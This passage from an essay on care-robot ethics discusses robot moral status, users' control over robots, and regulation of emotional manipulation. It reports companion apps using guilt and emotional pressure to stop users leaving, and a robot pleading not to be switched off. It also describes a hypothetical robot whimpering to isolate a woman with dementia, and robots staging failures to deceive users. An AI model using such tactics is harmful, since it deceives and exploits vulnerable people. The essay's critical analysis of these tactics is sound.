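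If Hobbit really can't find the keys, asking its user where they are is honest. In the laboratory, however, the researchers had arranged the failure, which is acceptable in an afternoon's experiment. A commercial robot that staged failures to make its user feel useful would deceive her every day. If she found out that it hadn't needed her help, she would probably feel more patronised than if it had just brought the keys.

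### Do a robot's needs count?

The computer scientist Christoph Bartneck, who in 2007 studied people's reluctance to switch robots off, doesn't think it is unkind to leave a robot alone in the dark. It might be if robots had feelings, but in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, he writes that today's robots "do not care" and have no intelligence that would justify keeping them on.

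In her 2010 paper *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people should build, sell and treat robots as tools. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, not mistreated persons. People design robots and choose their goals, so people are responsible for what the robots do. She thought that treating a robot as a person encourages its owner to give it time and concern that other people need, and makes it easier for a company to blame the robot for its own decisions. She also thought that makers should avoid building robots to which anyone would owe anything. They could, for example, back up a robot's memory elsewhere so that nobody would feel obliged to rescue it from a fire.

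Her advice suits care robots well, because users who already depend on other people shouldn't acquire duties to their equipment. But calling something a tool doesn't settle whether it can suffer. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think future robots could have minds like people's, and argue that such robots would deserve similar moral consideration. They propose that designers make each robot so that people's feelings toward it fit its moral status. By that standard, a robot shouldn't beg if it has no feelings, and one that could suffer shouldn't be designed to look like a household appliance.

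In 2022 the philosopher of technology Sven Nyholm argued that controlling a humanlike robot can be morally troubling even if the robot feels nothing. He pointed out that the value of control depends on who controls what, whereas writers such as Bostrom and Russell mostly treat control over machines as good and its loss as dangerous. Self-control is usually a virtue, for example, but complete control over another adult is a serious wrong. A robot that looks and behaves like a person can represent a person, so someone who wants to control it completely is acting out something that would be wrong to do to a human being, although the robot itself is not a victim. Because it could also be dangerous not to control such a robot, Nyholm recommends not making humanlike robots unless there is a strong reason to, as there may be for some kinds of therapy.

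He also argues that some machines are better understood as extensions of the people who use them, so controlling them is a form of self-control. A feeding arm on a wheelchair fits this description. A woman who stops it halfway to her mouth is controlling her own meal, and nobody would think she was bossing someone about. But if a company gave the arm a face and a hurt voice, stopping it might feel rude.

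Nyholm's worry about symbolism seems minor compared with a disabled user's need for control. If a humanoid robot lifts her out of bed, she should be able to command and stop it completely. If that looks awkward to others, it is a reason to change the robot's appearance or behaviour, not to weaken her control. Bryson would presumably agree, although she starts from the view that robots are tools, while Nyholm starts from what they can represent.

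### When attachment is good for business

A company can also profit when its product seems to need the user. In a 2025 paper, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion apps, which people chat with as friends or partners. The apps replied with emotional pressure about 40% of the time. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something she would miss or described holding her back.

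In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, replies like these produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as ordinary replies. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps showed no sign of these tactics, so companies can evidently make a companion app without them.

The finding only partly applies to robots. Nao's plea resembles the guilt-inducing replies and kept some people from switching the robot off, so the tactic can work for a machine with a body. A robot can also follow someone to the door. But some apps earn more when people chat for longer, whereas a company that sells a robot outright has already been paid. A maker that charges a monthly fee has more reason to make the robot painful to give up than to prolong each conversation. There seems to be no comparable study of how care robots respond when people say goodbye.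 It would be easy to do, since researchers could say goodbye to each model a few hundred times and repeat the test after every software update.

Unhappy customers put less pressure on companies in care than in other industries. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes from an app also made people more inclined to abandon it and criticise it to others. A care home resident who feels manipulated can't cancel the home's contract, and a manager who sees her with the robot all day may conclude that she loves it. People who had Hobbit at home usually got tired of it after about two hours and sent it back to its charger. If Hobbit had been scored on hours of interaction, it would have lost points each time.

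### Rules against manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some of this since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They apply even if the company didn't intend the distortion.

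A robot that asks for a hug is therefore legal. But suppose a robot whimpers whenever a woman with dementia gets up to join the others for lunch, and over several months she stops seeing anyone. The ban on exploiting vulnerability could well apply, since the Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time. Someone would have to show that the robot caused her isolation, though, and dementia often makes people withdraw anyway. The preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a cheap toy that always cries when someone puts it down might fall outside the Act even if it affected her in the same way, although consumer law might still apply.

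The Act also requires makers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Such a person would usually recognize a talking robot as an AI system, but the robot's user may not. Under the preamble, makers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but it doesn't specify how often makers should remind someone who forgets.

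China's measures on humanlike AI services, in force since July 2026, deal with emotional dependence more directly. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited companies from designing such services to replace social contact or induce dependence. It required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to let them leave easily, without obstruction. Companies had to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and to alert that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger. The draft also prohibited companies from offering older users a simulation of a relative. The final measures may not include all of these provisions.

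The ban on simulated relatives would protect people from a fraudster imitating a grandson, but it would also prevent a competent widow from choosing to hear a simulation of her late husband's voice. The rule about leaving is easier to defend, since people could still enjoy a robot's company and say goodnight without the robot arguing.
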